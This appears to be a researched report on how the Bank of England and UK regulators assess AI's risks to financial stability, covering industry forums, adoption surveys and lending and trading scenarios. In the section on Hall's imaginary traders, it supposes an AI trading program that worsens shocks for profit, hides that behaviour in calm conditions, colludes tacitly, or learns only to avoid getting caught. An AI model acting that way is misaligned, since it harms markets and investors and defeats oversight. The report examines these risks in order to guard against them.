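# The Bank of England on AI and financial stability

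## The Bank's role and its two forums with industry

The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, has legal objectives to maintain monetary and financial stability. Its staff have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect financial stability since 2019. Since then, banks and insurers have moved from fairly simple machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from past data, to large language models that write text and computer code. Some have begun to adopt AI agents, which plan and take actions towards a goal with some independence from people.

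Three public bodies share the work. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), a committee of the Bank, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. It publishes its judgements regularly, most recently in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also part of the Bank, supervises the safety and soundness of individual firms. It supervises around 1,330 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms, according to a letter to ministers from Woods and Breeden (2024), the Bank's deputy governors for prudential regulation and for financial stability. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate regulator, oversees how firms treat their customers and the integrity of markets. It ran both forums jointly with the Bank.

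Economists call the supervision of one firm's soundness microprudential and the oversight of the whole system macroprudential. The system needs its own overseer because a choice that is sensible for one firm can do harm when many firms make it together. For example, a fund might sell shares whenever its model signals rising risk. If only one fund does this, the sale protects its investors and barely moves the price. If fifty funds use models trained on the same data, they may all sell within the hour, and the falling price then triggers more selling. A supervisor who inspected each fund separately would miss this risk, called herding, because each model could pass careful testing. Similarly, if every bank sensibly picks the most reliable cloud computing company, the whole sector comes to depend on one supplier.

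### The AI Public-Private Forum, 2020–22

The Bank first tried to work through these questions with outsiders in the AI Public-Private Forum, which dealt mostly with individual firms. The Bank announced the forum in July 2019 and opened it with the FCA on 12 October 2020. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), more than 100 people applied and the regulators chose 21. The members came from banks such as Starling and Credit Suisse, the insurers Aviva and Royal London, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, and technology companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and IBM. They also included researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and University College London. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, co-chaired the forum with the FCA's Sheldon Mills and later Jessica Rusu. The Treasury and the data protection regulator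 were among five observers. Over a year, the members held four quarterly meetings and several workshops, all online.

Members spoke for themselves, not for their employers. Their findings carry a disclaimer that they should not be taken as the views of the Bank or the FCA, or as a sign of future policy. Shameek Kundu, one of the members, told WatersTechnology during the drafting that the recommendations were not expected to become a binding framework (*UK regulatory consultation hopes to bridge gaps in AI adoption*).

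The members traced risk from data to models to the people in charge. They argued that many of the benefits and dangers of AI start with the data. Firms were feeding their models satellite images, readings from devices in cars and other unconventional data, often bought from suppliers, and had trouble checking its quality, its origin and sometimes its legality. The international standard for banks' risk data, known as BCBS 239, covered accuracy, completeness and timeliness but not whether the data were representative, which matters a great deal for a model that learns from them. Members suggested adding that requirement, along with a short "data card" for each dataset. They also suggested that vendors disclose, as on a food label, how old the data are, how representative they are, and when anyone last asked permission to use them.

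Model risk is the loss a firm may suffer from decisions that rest on a faulty or misused model. Members thought most of the model risk in AI was not new, apart from the scale and speed at which AI operates and the complexity of the models. For example, a bank typically validates a model every quarter or every year, and a material change sends the model back through the full approval process. But a model that keeps learning from live data changes in many small steps, and it is unclear which step makes it a different model. Members likened this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Because approval is slow and costly, some developers counted only large changes as "material", which no guidance prevented. Members advised watching a model's outputs continuously and keeping a simple backup ready. They also asked the Bank and the FCA to consider rules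 like SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. Most AI in British finance at the time did not keep learning while in use, so much of this was a warning about later systems.

Members wanted a central body in each firm to set standards for AI, and the business area that used a model to be accountable for its results. They acknowledged that the independent risk staff who are supposed to challenge the people building and using models often lacked the skills to do so. Closer work between the two teams would spread those skills, but it would also erode the independence that risk staff need to challenge models effectively.

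Risks to the system as a whole got only one box at the end of the chapter on model risk and a column in an annex table. The box covers herding, sudden crashes and cyber attacks, as well as the less familiar danger of models interacting. When one model's output is another's input, the goal set for the first can cause unwanted behaviour in the second, and a network of simple models can behave in ways nobody predicted. Members asked how much weight to give to system-wide monitoring but left the question open. They advised firms to think about the wider effects of their models. Firms can do this only to a limited extent because they cannot see what models their competitors are running.

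### Old rules for new technology

Members mainly wanted the regulators to clarify how existing rules applied to AI. The regulators responded with DP5/22, a discussion paper, which is used to gather opinion before deciding whether to propose rules. It ran from 11 October 2022 to 10 February 2023 (FCA, 2023). The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a feedback statement, summarises the 54 responses. Almost a quarter came from industry bodies and a fifth from banks.

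Most respondents opposed a legal definition of AI for finance. They said a definition would date quickly and cover either too much software or too little, and that firms might arrange their systems to fall outside it. Most wanted technology-neutral rules focused on outcomes. If a lender must treat borrowers fairly, for example, the duty is the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes the decision. Such rules can also remain useful as models change. These are good arguments, although firms and their trade bodies have an obvious interest in fewer new rules. Respondents also wanted more guidance on models bought from third parties and on what fairness means for an AI model. Some raised system-wide risks, including herding through shared third-party models and AI that makes a flash crash worse. One pointed out that the European Union's draft AI law ranked systems by their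 impact on people, and so might not treat algorithmic trading as high risk even though it could threaten financial stability.

The Bank and the PRA take a "technology-agnostic" approach, meaning that they do not usually require or forbid a particular technology, though Woods and Breeden added that "technology-agnostic does not mean technology-blind". As of April 2024, neither institution had issued guidance specific to AI. They pointed instead to existing general rules, two of which were the most important.

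The PRA published SS1/23, its model risk principles for banks, in May 2023 and brought them into effect a year later. Banks within their scope must keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and put a senior manager in charge of model risk. The PRA expects more validation and control for more complex models, and the principles also cover models bought from others and models that recalibrate themselves. Explainability counts towards a model's complexity, and each bank defines the term for itself, but the principles do not require banks to make their algorithms explainable. They apply only to banks and building societies with permission to use internal models, which in 2024 meant 23 firms. Those firms make up a large part of British banking, but the principles do not cover insurers or the remaining banks. Woods and Breeden said they would consider extending the principles to more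 firms later.

The other is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which each of a firm's main activities must have a named senior manager who is responsible for it, including any material use of AI. If the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it, the regulator can take action against the manager personally. The head of operations is responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk officer for overall risk management. DP5/22 asked whether firms should have a separate senior responsibility for AI. Most respondents said no, because AI is used throughout a firm and the managers of each business should stay accountable for it. A minority thought naming one person would give firms an incentive to oversee it.

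The regime prevents a firm from avoiding responsibility by blaming an AI model. It gives less guidance on what a manager must do to avoid being held at fault when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, and most respondents to DP5/22 wanted practical guidance on this. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, covered in Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (July 2026), left the regime unchanged. Respondents may still get some guidance, because the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

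In late 2025 the Bank held three roundtables, one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with global systemically important banks and one with insurers. According to the Bank's summary, participants in all three supported the PRA's framework, several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several said that as generative AI and agents spread, firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, by understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Agents also make it harder to rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what a system does. Participants suggested more testing, more monitoring and firmer limits on what a whole system may do. The framework's principles may therefore be flexible enough to last, even if banks have to replace the routines they built around them.

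Participants also said that risk departments were cautious, partly because they lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to prove compliance, but disagreed about whether that caution was excessive. They said AI suppliers often did not know what a regulated firm needs in a contract, and some expected switching suppliers to become harder once agents were built into a firm's core processes. Participants also complained that differences between British, American and European rules raised the cost of compliance, and that the impact assessments data protection law sometimes requires slowed the introduction of new AI systems. Some asked the regulators to share examples of good and bad practice. In November 2025 the PRA had published slides on how firms were applying SS1/23 to AI, and in October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor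 practice.

In January 2026 ministers, who were pressing for growth, asked regulators for plans to enable safe AI innovation. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank and the PRA on 1 April. Most of their plan continued existing work. They would build on the model risk principles, have supervisors discuss AI with firms, repeat the roundtables and run a fourth survey of AI use, which has since been published. The PRA would report on progress each year in its business plan and annual report. They kept under review whether AI needed "further action or guardrails". Later that month Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank had rejected a charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

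### The AI Consortium

The 2022 report had urged the regulators to continue the discussion, and on 2 May 2025 the Bank and the FCA launched a successor to the first forum. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page, it aims to identify how firms use AI or could use it, discuss the benefits and risks for firms and the wider system, and inform the regulators' approach. Sarah Breeden of the Bank co-chairs it, at first with Sarah Pritchard of the FCA and now with David Geale, also of the FCA. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* lists 26 members, including people from HSBC, Goldman Sachs, Lloyds, the London Stock Exchange Group and Bloomberg. Harriet Rees of Starling and Kate Rosenshine of Microsoft were also members of the earlier forum. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI and computing to banks, both have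 seats, so they are helping to judge how far banks depend on such suppliers.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for the first meeting, like those for every later meeting, state that members' views are not Bank policy and do not record which member said what. At the first meeting, Breeden stressed the macroprudential view, and members' first concerns matched it: reliance on a few suppliers, similar models that amplify weaknesses under stress, and flaws that pass from one model to another. Members also raised biased credit scoring, fraud and misleading AI-generated information in markets. By the autumn they had formed four working groups, and the Bank of England's October 2025 minutes set out the groups' subjects.

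The group on supplier concentration began with the small number of companies that provide AI models and the computing power behind them. It added the disruption a model update can cause, limits on computing capacity, the lack of minimum standards for suppliers, and a shortage of skilled staff. In February 2026, members said that suppliers changed their models at short notice and that client firms could see little of what had changed, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). If many firms use the same model, one update can cause errors in all of them at once. By June the group had surveyed its own professional contacts and concluded that concentration is inherent to the business, especially in models and computing, where there are few alternatives. The minutes give no sample size or figures, so the survey is best read as informed opinion.

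A second group studied "edge cases", valuable new uses of AI that bring risks ordinary controls were not designed for. Members warned that pressure to show a return on AI spending could shorten development times. They also said that firms using different models can still fail together if their systems are fast, autonomous and built on shared components. This led to a debate about whether the regime would still be neutral about technology if certain AI systems needed their own circuit breakers, which halt activity at a preset limit. Some members answered that the underlying principles, such as financial stability and consumer protection, stay the same whatever the tool, and the group thought special controls could still be right for the riskiest uses. By June the group had a procedure for when a system's output goes wrong: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather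 the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls fixed in advance.

The group working on explainability found the term hard to define and settled on judging it by outcomes, namely whether people can understand how a decision came about and whether the system is behaving as intended. The group also ran into a practical difficulty with SS1/23, described in the Bank of England's June 2026 minutes: banks often class generative AI as high risk under the principles, then find it hard to match their controls to the actual danger. The group proposed taking account of safeguards already in place and assessing the whole system of connected models as well as each part, since a supplier can update one part without changing the rest.

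The group on contagion, the spread of trouble from firm to firm, came closest to the FPC's own concerns, and Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, attended its October meeting. Members gave the example of firms that use the same AI model to help write software, and so end up with similar programs and similar faults. In February they discussed kill switches, which shut a system down at once. Agents may act too fast for a person to decide in time, and shutting down a faulty system might also stop payments across the country. Some members asked whether any of this was new, given that algorithms have traded for years. Others replied that AI operates at a larger scale and, unlike older trading programs, may respond differently to the same input. By June the group had distinguished fast contagion, which can follow a supplier's outage within minutes, from slow contagion, in which similar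 errors build up in many firms and show only when someone compares them. It suggested that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain AI's behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

That question shows how much the two forums differed. Neither had the power to make rules or demand information from firms. The first forum's members could still ask for things that a regulator could supply by writing to firms one at a time, and they got several of them: a paper on how existing rules applied, model risk principles for banks, and a continuing forum. It is hard to know how much of this the forum caused, since the PRA already had model risk principles for stress tests. The forum's members also wanted an audit regime for AI and professional standards for data scientists, but neither appears in the 2026 letter to ministers.

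Members of the Consortium have suggested voluntary reporting of AI outputs, common standards for reporting incidents, and war games that simulate a crisis. Slow contagion can only be seen by comparing data from many firms, and a useful test of contagion would have to involve several of them. Firms have little reason to tell competitors about their failures, so regulators would probably have to collect much of this information themselves.

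Breeden and Woods promised a Consortium report in 2026. In June the co-chairs said a final publication would follow later in the year, and a second phase of the Consortium would come after it. There was no sign of the report by early December.

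## Four surveys of how firms use AI

The Bank relies for its figures on surveys of financial firms that it ran with the FCA in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The FPC uses them to monitor the spread of AI. Some results are shares of firms, and others are shares of AI systems, which the earlier reports call applications or use cases. A system is everything that serves one business purpose, such as screening payments for fraud, and it may contain several models.

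### The first two surveys, 2019 and 2022

In the first half of 2019 the Bank of England and the FCA sent a questionnaire about machine learning to 287 firms, including banks, insurers, fund managers, exchanges and consumer lenders, and 106 replied. According to the Bank's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), the Bank aimed to cover a large share of the firms it regulates and added several small ones because they were advanced in machine learning. The FCA picked the firms with the highest or fastest-growing income in each sector. About 81% of the Bank's firms replied, but only 28% of the FCA's.

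Two thirds of respondents already had machine learning in live use, meaning that it supported dealings with clients, business decisions or transactions. The median firm used it in two business areas, and only 15 firms had more than ten live applications. The most common uses were detecting fraud and money laundering, and customer service and marketing. Firms thought machine learning could amplify existing risks but would not necessarily create new ones, and they said old IT systems and poor data held them back more than regulation did.

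The 2022 survey was smaller, with 71 replies from the 168 firms the regulators approached. Of those replies, 51 came from firms on the Bank's list, and none came from small fintech companies or start-ups. According to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), 72% of respondents were using or developing machine learning, and 79% of their applications were in wide use or critical to some part of the business. Respondents rated the risks low to medium and expected them to stay that way for three years. Almost half said that financial regulation constrained them, though only 5% called it a large constraint.

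Dependence on suppliers was modest in 2022, when 18% of applications ran on cloud platforms. The share was 74% among insurers and 8% among banks. Respondents named 36 suppliers of models, and the most popular served 7% of firms. But they named only ten cloud providers, and 43% of the firms that used the cloud used the same one.

### The 2024 survey

The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came two years after ChatGPT's release. The regulators widened the subject from machine learning to AI, which they defined as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", and added questions about generative AI. The survey covers 118 firms: 50 UK banks, 19 insurers, 18 international banks and 31 lenders, investment firms, exchanges, payment companies and others. It does not report how many firms were approached, so the response rate can't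 be calculated.

Three quarters of respondents were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to within three years. Adoption was highest among insurers (95%) and international banks (94%). The median respondent had nine use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. Many use cases relied on older technology. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction, accounted for 32% of use cases, and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%.

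Outside companies had done most of the work of building or deploying a third of use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The share was nearly two thirds in human resources and in risk and compliance, which is meant to check other people's models. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022.

Respondents said that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. While 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, 46% said they had only a partial understanding. The Bank and the FCA attributed this partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Respondents ranked cyber security as the greatest risk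 to the whole financial system, followed by dependence on critical suppliers and then shared data and models.

### How firms use AI in 2026

*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026) says that the fourth survey was voluntary but that the regulators encouraged every firm to take part. The regulators published the results on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Of all respondents, 86% were using AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported.

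Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The regulators asked how much freedom the agents had, on a four-step scale.

- **Decision support (80% of firms).** The agent gathers the customer's history and recommends whether to block the payment. An employee decides.
- **Action within set rules (46%).** The agent blocks the payment itself, but only if it meets conditions that the bank fixed in advance.
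- **Conditional autonomy (22%).** The agent handles the case but needs a person's approval for certain actions, such as freezing the account.
- **Broad autonomy (2%).** The agent opens a case and freezes the account, with little human involvement at the time.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one firm can have agents at several steps. The 2% figure for broad autonomy represents about two of the 105 firms, so one more firm would raise it by about a percentage point.

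Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and for writing software. About 16% use them for automated messages to customers, and 34% expect to within a year. No more than 9% use or plan to use them for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Trading by autonomous agents is therefore still mostly a future risk in Britain.

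Dependence on suppliers has kept growing. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside companies now supply 39% of all systems and 53% of high-materiality ones, those that firms rate as highly important to their business. In 2024 the shares were 33% and 35%. The new figures imply that bought systems are now nearly twice as likely as in-house ones to be rated high-materiality. Three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

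While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built, only 24% said the same of third-party systems. For those, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. More than half (54%) had trouble applying the model risk principles to suppliers' models, which supports Consortium members' complaints about updates they could not inspect.

Controls are also weaker once a system is running. Of the firms that completed the questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for leakage. A policy alone does not show a firm that a supplier has changed a model since the firm approved it. Participants in the Bank's roundtables had suggested more monitoring.

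Respondents are more worried than they were. Some 57% rate the current risk of criminals or others exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expect it to be high or severe within one to three years. For dependence on critical suppliers, the figures are 40% and 63%.

### Comparing the surveys

Lined up by year, the headline figures seem to show steady adoption and, since 2022, growing dependence on suppliers.

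| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms approached | 287 | 168 | Not published | Open to all |
| Responses | 106 | 71 | 118 | 196 |
| Subject | Machine learning | Machine learning | AI | AI, including agents |
| Firms using it | 67% | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Systems from third parties | 24% | 17% | 33% | 39% |

The first two columns give reason for caution about the rest. They show use falling by nine percentage points between 2019 and 2022, but it is very unlikely that firms were abandoning machine learning. A different set of respondents probably explains most of the drop. Even a random sample of 71 firms would have a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and these samples were not random. The 2022 report did not show a fall because it compared the 67% of firms with live applications in 2019 with the 72% that were using or developing them in 2022. The 2024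 report split that 72% into 58% using and 14% planning.

The increase from 75% to 86% is about as large as that apparent fall. It is probably real, since the direction fits what else is known about AI in those two years, but the surveys cannot measure its size precisely. As DIGIT notes, the regulators cautioned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons. The share of third-party systems fell from 24% to 17% between the first two surveys, and the Bank and the FCA described those figures as in line with each other. The latest increase, from 33% to 39%, is slightly smaller than that fall. The doubling between 2022 and 2024 is stronger evidence of a change.

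Firms that use AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2019, four of the firms regulated by the Bank did not submit complete answers because they had no machine learning, and the Bank and the FCA acknowledged that others had probably not replied for the same reason. If none of the firms that failed to reply used machine learning, the share of users among all 287 firms would have been about a quarter instead of two thirds. The 2026 questions about agents have the same problem. If 84 of the 105 firms that finished the questionnaire had agents, the share among all 196 respondents could be anywhere from 43% to 89%, depending on the other 91.

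A government survey in early 2025 found a far lower rate, with 21% of firms in finance and real estate combined having adopted AI. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which reports this figure, notes that adoption across the economy was more than twice as high in larger firms as in smaller ones. Neither the Bank's figures nor the government's are wrong, but they measure different groups of firms. The Bank's 75% and 86% don't show how many British financial firms use AI, because its surveys lean towards large firms. That is less of a problem for studying financial stability, because the failure of a big bank does far more damage than the failure of a small broker.

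Shares of systems have a different weakness, which is that a few large firms can change the national figure. According to Wraight, the ten firms that reported the most systems in 2026 account for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. If those ten firms had raised their third-party share from 33% to 47% and no other firm had changed, the overall share would have risen from 33% to 39%. A large bank could also change the results by counting each office assistant as a separate system.

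The official reports sometimes confuse shares of firms with shares of use cases. The 2022 report says that 83% of respondents built their applications in-house, but the 2024 report treats the remaining 17% as a share of use cases. The 2024 report also describes automated decision-making as a share of use cases in the text but as a percentage of firms beside the chart.

This matters most for the two figures of 2% for autonomy, because the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same between 2024 and 2026. Suppose that 100 firms have 50 systems each, or 5,000 in all. If 2% of the systems are fully autonomous, there are 100 of them, which could be spread across every firm or concentrated in two. If 2% of the firms have one broadly autonomous agent each, there are only two such agents, or 0.04%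 of all systems.

The definitions differ as well. The 2024 question was about decisions that AI makes without a person, which could include a simple model's decision to decline a suspicious card payment. The 2026 question was about agents that can both start actions and carry them out. Comparing the two figures cannot show whether autonomy has risen or fallen.

Ratings of materiality also need careful interpretation. Firms rated 16% of systems as highly important in 2024 and about 7% in 2026, yet the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms replied, and the additional systems were mostly tools that firms consider minor. Two banks could rate the same system differently because each firm makes its own rating, using guidance that mentions the number of customers affected, the sums at stake and the possible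 effect on the firm's solvency.

Even careful ratings measure only how much a system matters to the firm that uses it. Even if every bank gives a coding assistant a low rating, it may still cause the shared software faults that concerned the Consortium's contagion group.

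## How AI could destabilise lending and trading

*Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), names four areas where AI could threaten the financial system as a whole: the core financial decisions of banks and insurers, financial markets, reliance on a small number of AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. In lending and trading, the damage would come from financial firms' own decisions rather than from outside disruption, such as a cyber attack or a supplier failure. It could be severe even if each firm managed its own risks well.

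### Many lenders with one flaw

The FPC worried that many lenders might rely on the same open-source model components or data libraries, and that these might contain an unnoticed error. This invented case shows how such an error could cause a shortage of credit.

1. Several large banks build their credit models on the same dataset, which comes mostly from years of low interest rates. The models underestimate how many small companies will default when rates are high.
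2. Each bank charges these companies too little interest and lends them too much. A bank with a more accurate model would quote higher rates and lose customers, so competition does not correct the error.
3. Interest rates rise and many of the companies default. The banks all lose money at once. If they used the same models to decide how much to set aside for bad loans, they have also set aside too little.
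4. To protect their remaining capital, the banks lend less, even to companies that could easily repay. Investors may also lose confidence in banks that have not reported any losses.

The FPC compared this kind of failure with the financial crisis of 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced the risk in repackaged debt. That happened without modern AI, but AI could make a repeat more likely if it leads banks to share more components, and harder to prevent if nobody can explain what the models are doing. Tests on past data might not reveal the flaw in the example, because those data have the same gap.

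A shared flaw could also shut some households and companies out of credit or insurance. If they challenged the decisions in court, firms might owe them compensation, and the FPC expected it to be difficult in practice to establish who was liable for a model's decision.

How likely this is depends on which models lenders adopt. In April 2025 the FPC described AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy overall. Some banks were using established techniques such as gradient boosting to screen applicants, score them, set prices and provide for losses. Insurers already used AI widely in pricing and underwriting. A bank that trains such a model on its own customers' records is less likely to share an error with its rivals than one that buys a large general-purpose model from the same supplier as its rivals.

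### Similar positions and forced sales

In markets, the FPC was mainly concerned that traders might herd, taking increasingly similar positions because they use the same few models or the same data, or because their separately designed models converge. This is most dangerous when they have borrowed to fund those positions.

A fund holds £10bn of bonds, funded by £2bn from its investors, which is its equity, and £8bn of borrowing. It must keep its assets at five times its equity. If bond prices fall by 2%, the bonds are worth £9.8bn. The debt is still £8bn, so the equity falls to £1.8bn. Five times that is £9bn, so the fund has to sell £0.8bn of bonds to repay debt.

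Suppose every £1bn of sales lowers the price by another 0.1%. The fund's sale lowers it by 0.08%, so the fund loses about £7m on the bonds it still owns and has to sell about £30m more. Each further sale is smaller than the last, and the selling soon stops.

Suppose that ten such funds hold the same bonds because they share a model. Together they sell £8bn, which lowers the price by 0.8% and forces them to sell about £2.9bn more. The first round of sales is ten times as large as it would be with one fund, and the second round is a hundred times as large. By the time the selling stops, they have sold about £12.4bn. With 28 funds, the second round would be about as large as the first.

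Borrowing forces the funds to sell. The shared model put them all into the same bonds, though human managers could do that too. The FPC acknowledged that this risk was not new and had already studied it in its system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise on how banks, funds and other firms would react to a shock and to one another. It said that if AI did make positions much more similar, it might need to adjust its existing work on borrowing by funds and other non-banks. Limiting borrowing could help a good deal. If the ten funds in the example had to keep their assets at only twice their equity, the same 2% fall would make them sell £2bn and then about £0.2bn, whatever software had picked the bonds.

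### Hall's two imaginary traders

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) considered whether AI would make traders more alike. The FPC's paper later drew on his argument. Speaking for himself, he offered a thought experiment about two future trading programs, Val and Flo. Both are built on deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable connections and are hard to interpret.

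Val estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the market price differs. If it can absorb more data than people can, and faster, it will earn more than they do. Investors will then move their money to programs like Val, and human traders will lose their funding and leave. Prices should become more accurate as a result. Something similar happened during Hall's career as a trader. He used to compete to be first to trade on new economic data, but no sensible person now expects to do that profitably against machines.

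But Hall expected such a market to be fragile. In one experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then identified the animal, with high confidence, as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A human manager would struggle to tell whether the program had made an error or found something important. As more money follows one strategy, its profits also shrink, and traders have to borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998.

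Hall argued that AI could lead to herding because firms will have little reason to pay for a different kind of model once the industry agrees on the best design and models can take in all machine-readable data. Human traders differ partly because none can take in everything, and he argued that these limits make markets more varied and therefore better able to absorb surprises. He called this an intuition, and said that models trained on different data or for different time horizons might turn out to be as varied as people. He also said that new models could well increase variety at first and reduce it later.

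Flo predicts what other traders will do. It will sell an asset that is already cheap if it expects others to sell, which pushes the price further from its true value. High-frequency trading programs already try to anticipate other traders' orders over very short periods. Hall imagined a more capable version that learns by trial and error in a market full of other learning programs. It might learn that it makes its largest profits when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to make any shock worse. This behaviour might appear only when a shock arrived, so nobody would notice it on ordinary days. Hall also asked why such a program would not try to make instability more likely. The FPC repeated both concerns in 2025.

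Programs like Flo could also collude without anyone telling them to. Two traders who meet repeatedly can both earn more by holding back than by competing hard, provided each expects the other to retaliate if it starts competing hard. Hall cited simulations by the finance researchers Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which AI traders in some settings earned almost as much as a full cartel would. Where prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to hold back until a price movement triggered retaliation. Where there was a lot of noise, they all learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases trading became harder and prices carried less information. These results suggest that regulators could not rely on finding an intention to collude or messages between firms, although simulations are not evidence that real traders collude.

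Hall wanted firms to test trading programs alongside other programs in simulated markets, limit how much the programs could lose, and have a person oversee them with a kill switch. Firms could also train the programs on the regulators' rulebook, much as the AI company Anthropic had trained a model to follow a written "constitution". They would then have to check that a program had learned to follow the rules and not just to avoid getting caught breaking them.

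Hall also recognised that limits on losses have a drawback, because programs with similar limits may all sell together, as the funds in the bond example did.

### Reasons for doubt

The FPC gave several reasons why AI might make markets safer. Prices could incorporate new information faster. Funds could use data better to manage their risks, so fewer would be forced to sell after a price fall. Investment managers could tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make holdings less alike. It is uncertain how much tailoring would help, because portfolios that differ in detail may still share the large positions that matter in a crisis.

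The FPC's paper offers better evidence by describing what systematic hedge funds and principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were doing in 2025. These firms had used statistical models for decades and had added decision trees and neural networks, mostly built in-house. They used these models mainly to predict prices in markets with plenty of good data, such as shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives. Where firms used neural networks, the systems largely followed fixed rules, with a person involved. Hall had described a similar practice, with firms using deep learning to look for trading signals and then putting the signals into simpler, more predictable programs.

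Firms were experimenting with autonomous trading strategies but struggled with them. A program that decides what to buy, when, how much and at what risk needs far more good data than one that only predicts a price, and many markets lack that data. Neural networks can also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training data. Firms had commercial reasons to be cautious, since an unpredictable program could lose them a lot of money or break market abuse rules.

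No technique was generally outperforming the others, or even the firms' older strategies. This is evidence against herding in the near term, because Hall's argument depends on the industry agreeing on a best design. It is weaker evidence about the long term, when the FPC thought these firms might adopt neural networks more widely.

Many firms buy language models from the same few suppliers. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports trading experiments in which language models relied more on an asset's fundamental value than people did, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Their written strategies also varied less than people's. A market of such traders might seldom form bubbles but still react too uniformly to bad news.

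### The Treasury Committee and the Bank's reply

In April 2025 the FPC responded mainly with a plan to monitor AI through the surveys, the Consortium, supervisors' contacts with firms, conversations with traders, and market data on volatility and positions. It warned that AI is particularly hard to monitor because firms use it inside their own processes, and its effects may not show up in market data or in the usual measures of firms' resilience. If the risks grew, the FPC could add reports of AI incidents, closer supervision of particular uses such as lending, and system-wide exercises. The monitoring was partly meant to show when further measures would be appropriate, but the FPC did not specify a level of adoption or similarity at which it would act.

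In October 2025 Hall told the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank, that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He said the job for the moment was to monitor whether AI was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed any risks, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank did become concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

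In a January 2026 report, the Committee criticised what it called a "wait-and-see" approach. It said the Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. A stress test assesses whether firms, or the whole system, could withstand a severe hypothetical shock. The Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers, whose failure could threaten stability, as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would place them under direct oversight. The Committee said the FPC should use its power to make formal recommendations to the Treasury if designation was slow.

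On 1 April, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Much of her letter lists work the Bank had already done, including its discussion paper, model risk principles, surveys and roundtables. She also reported the FPC's latest assessment, published the same day, that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

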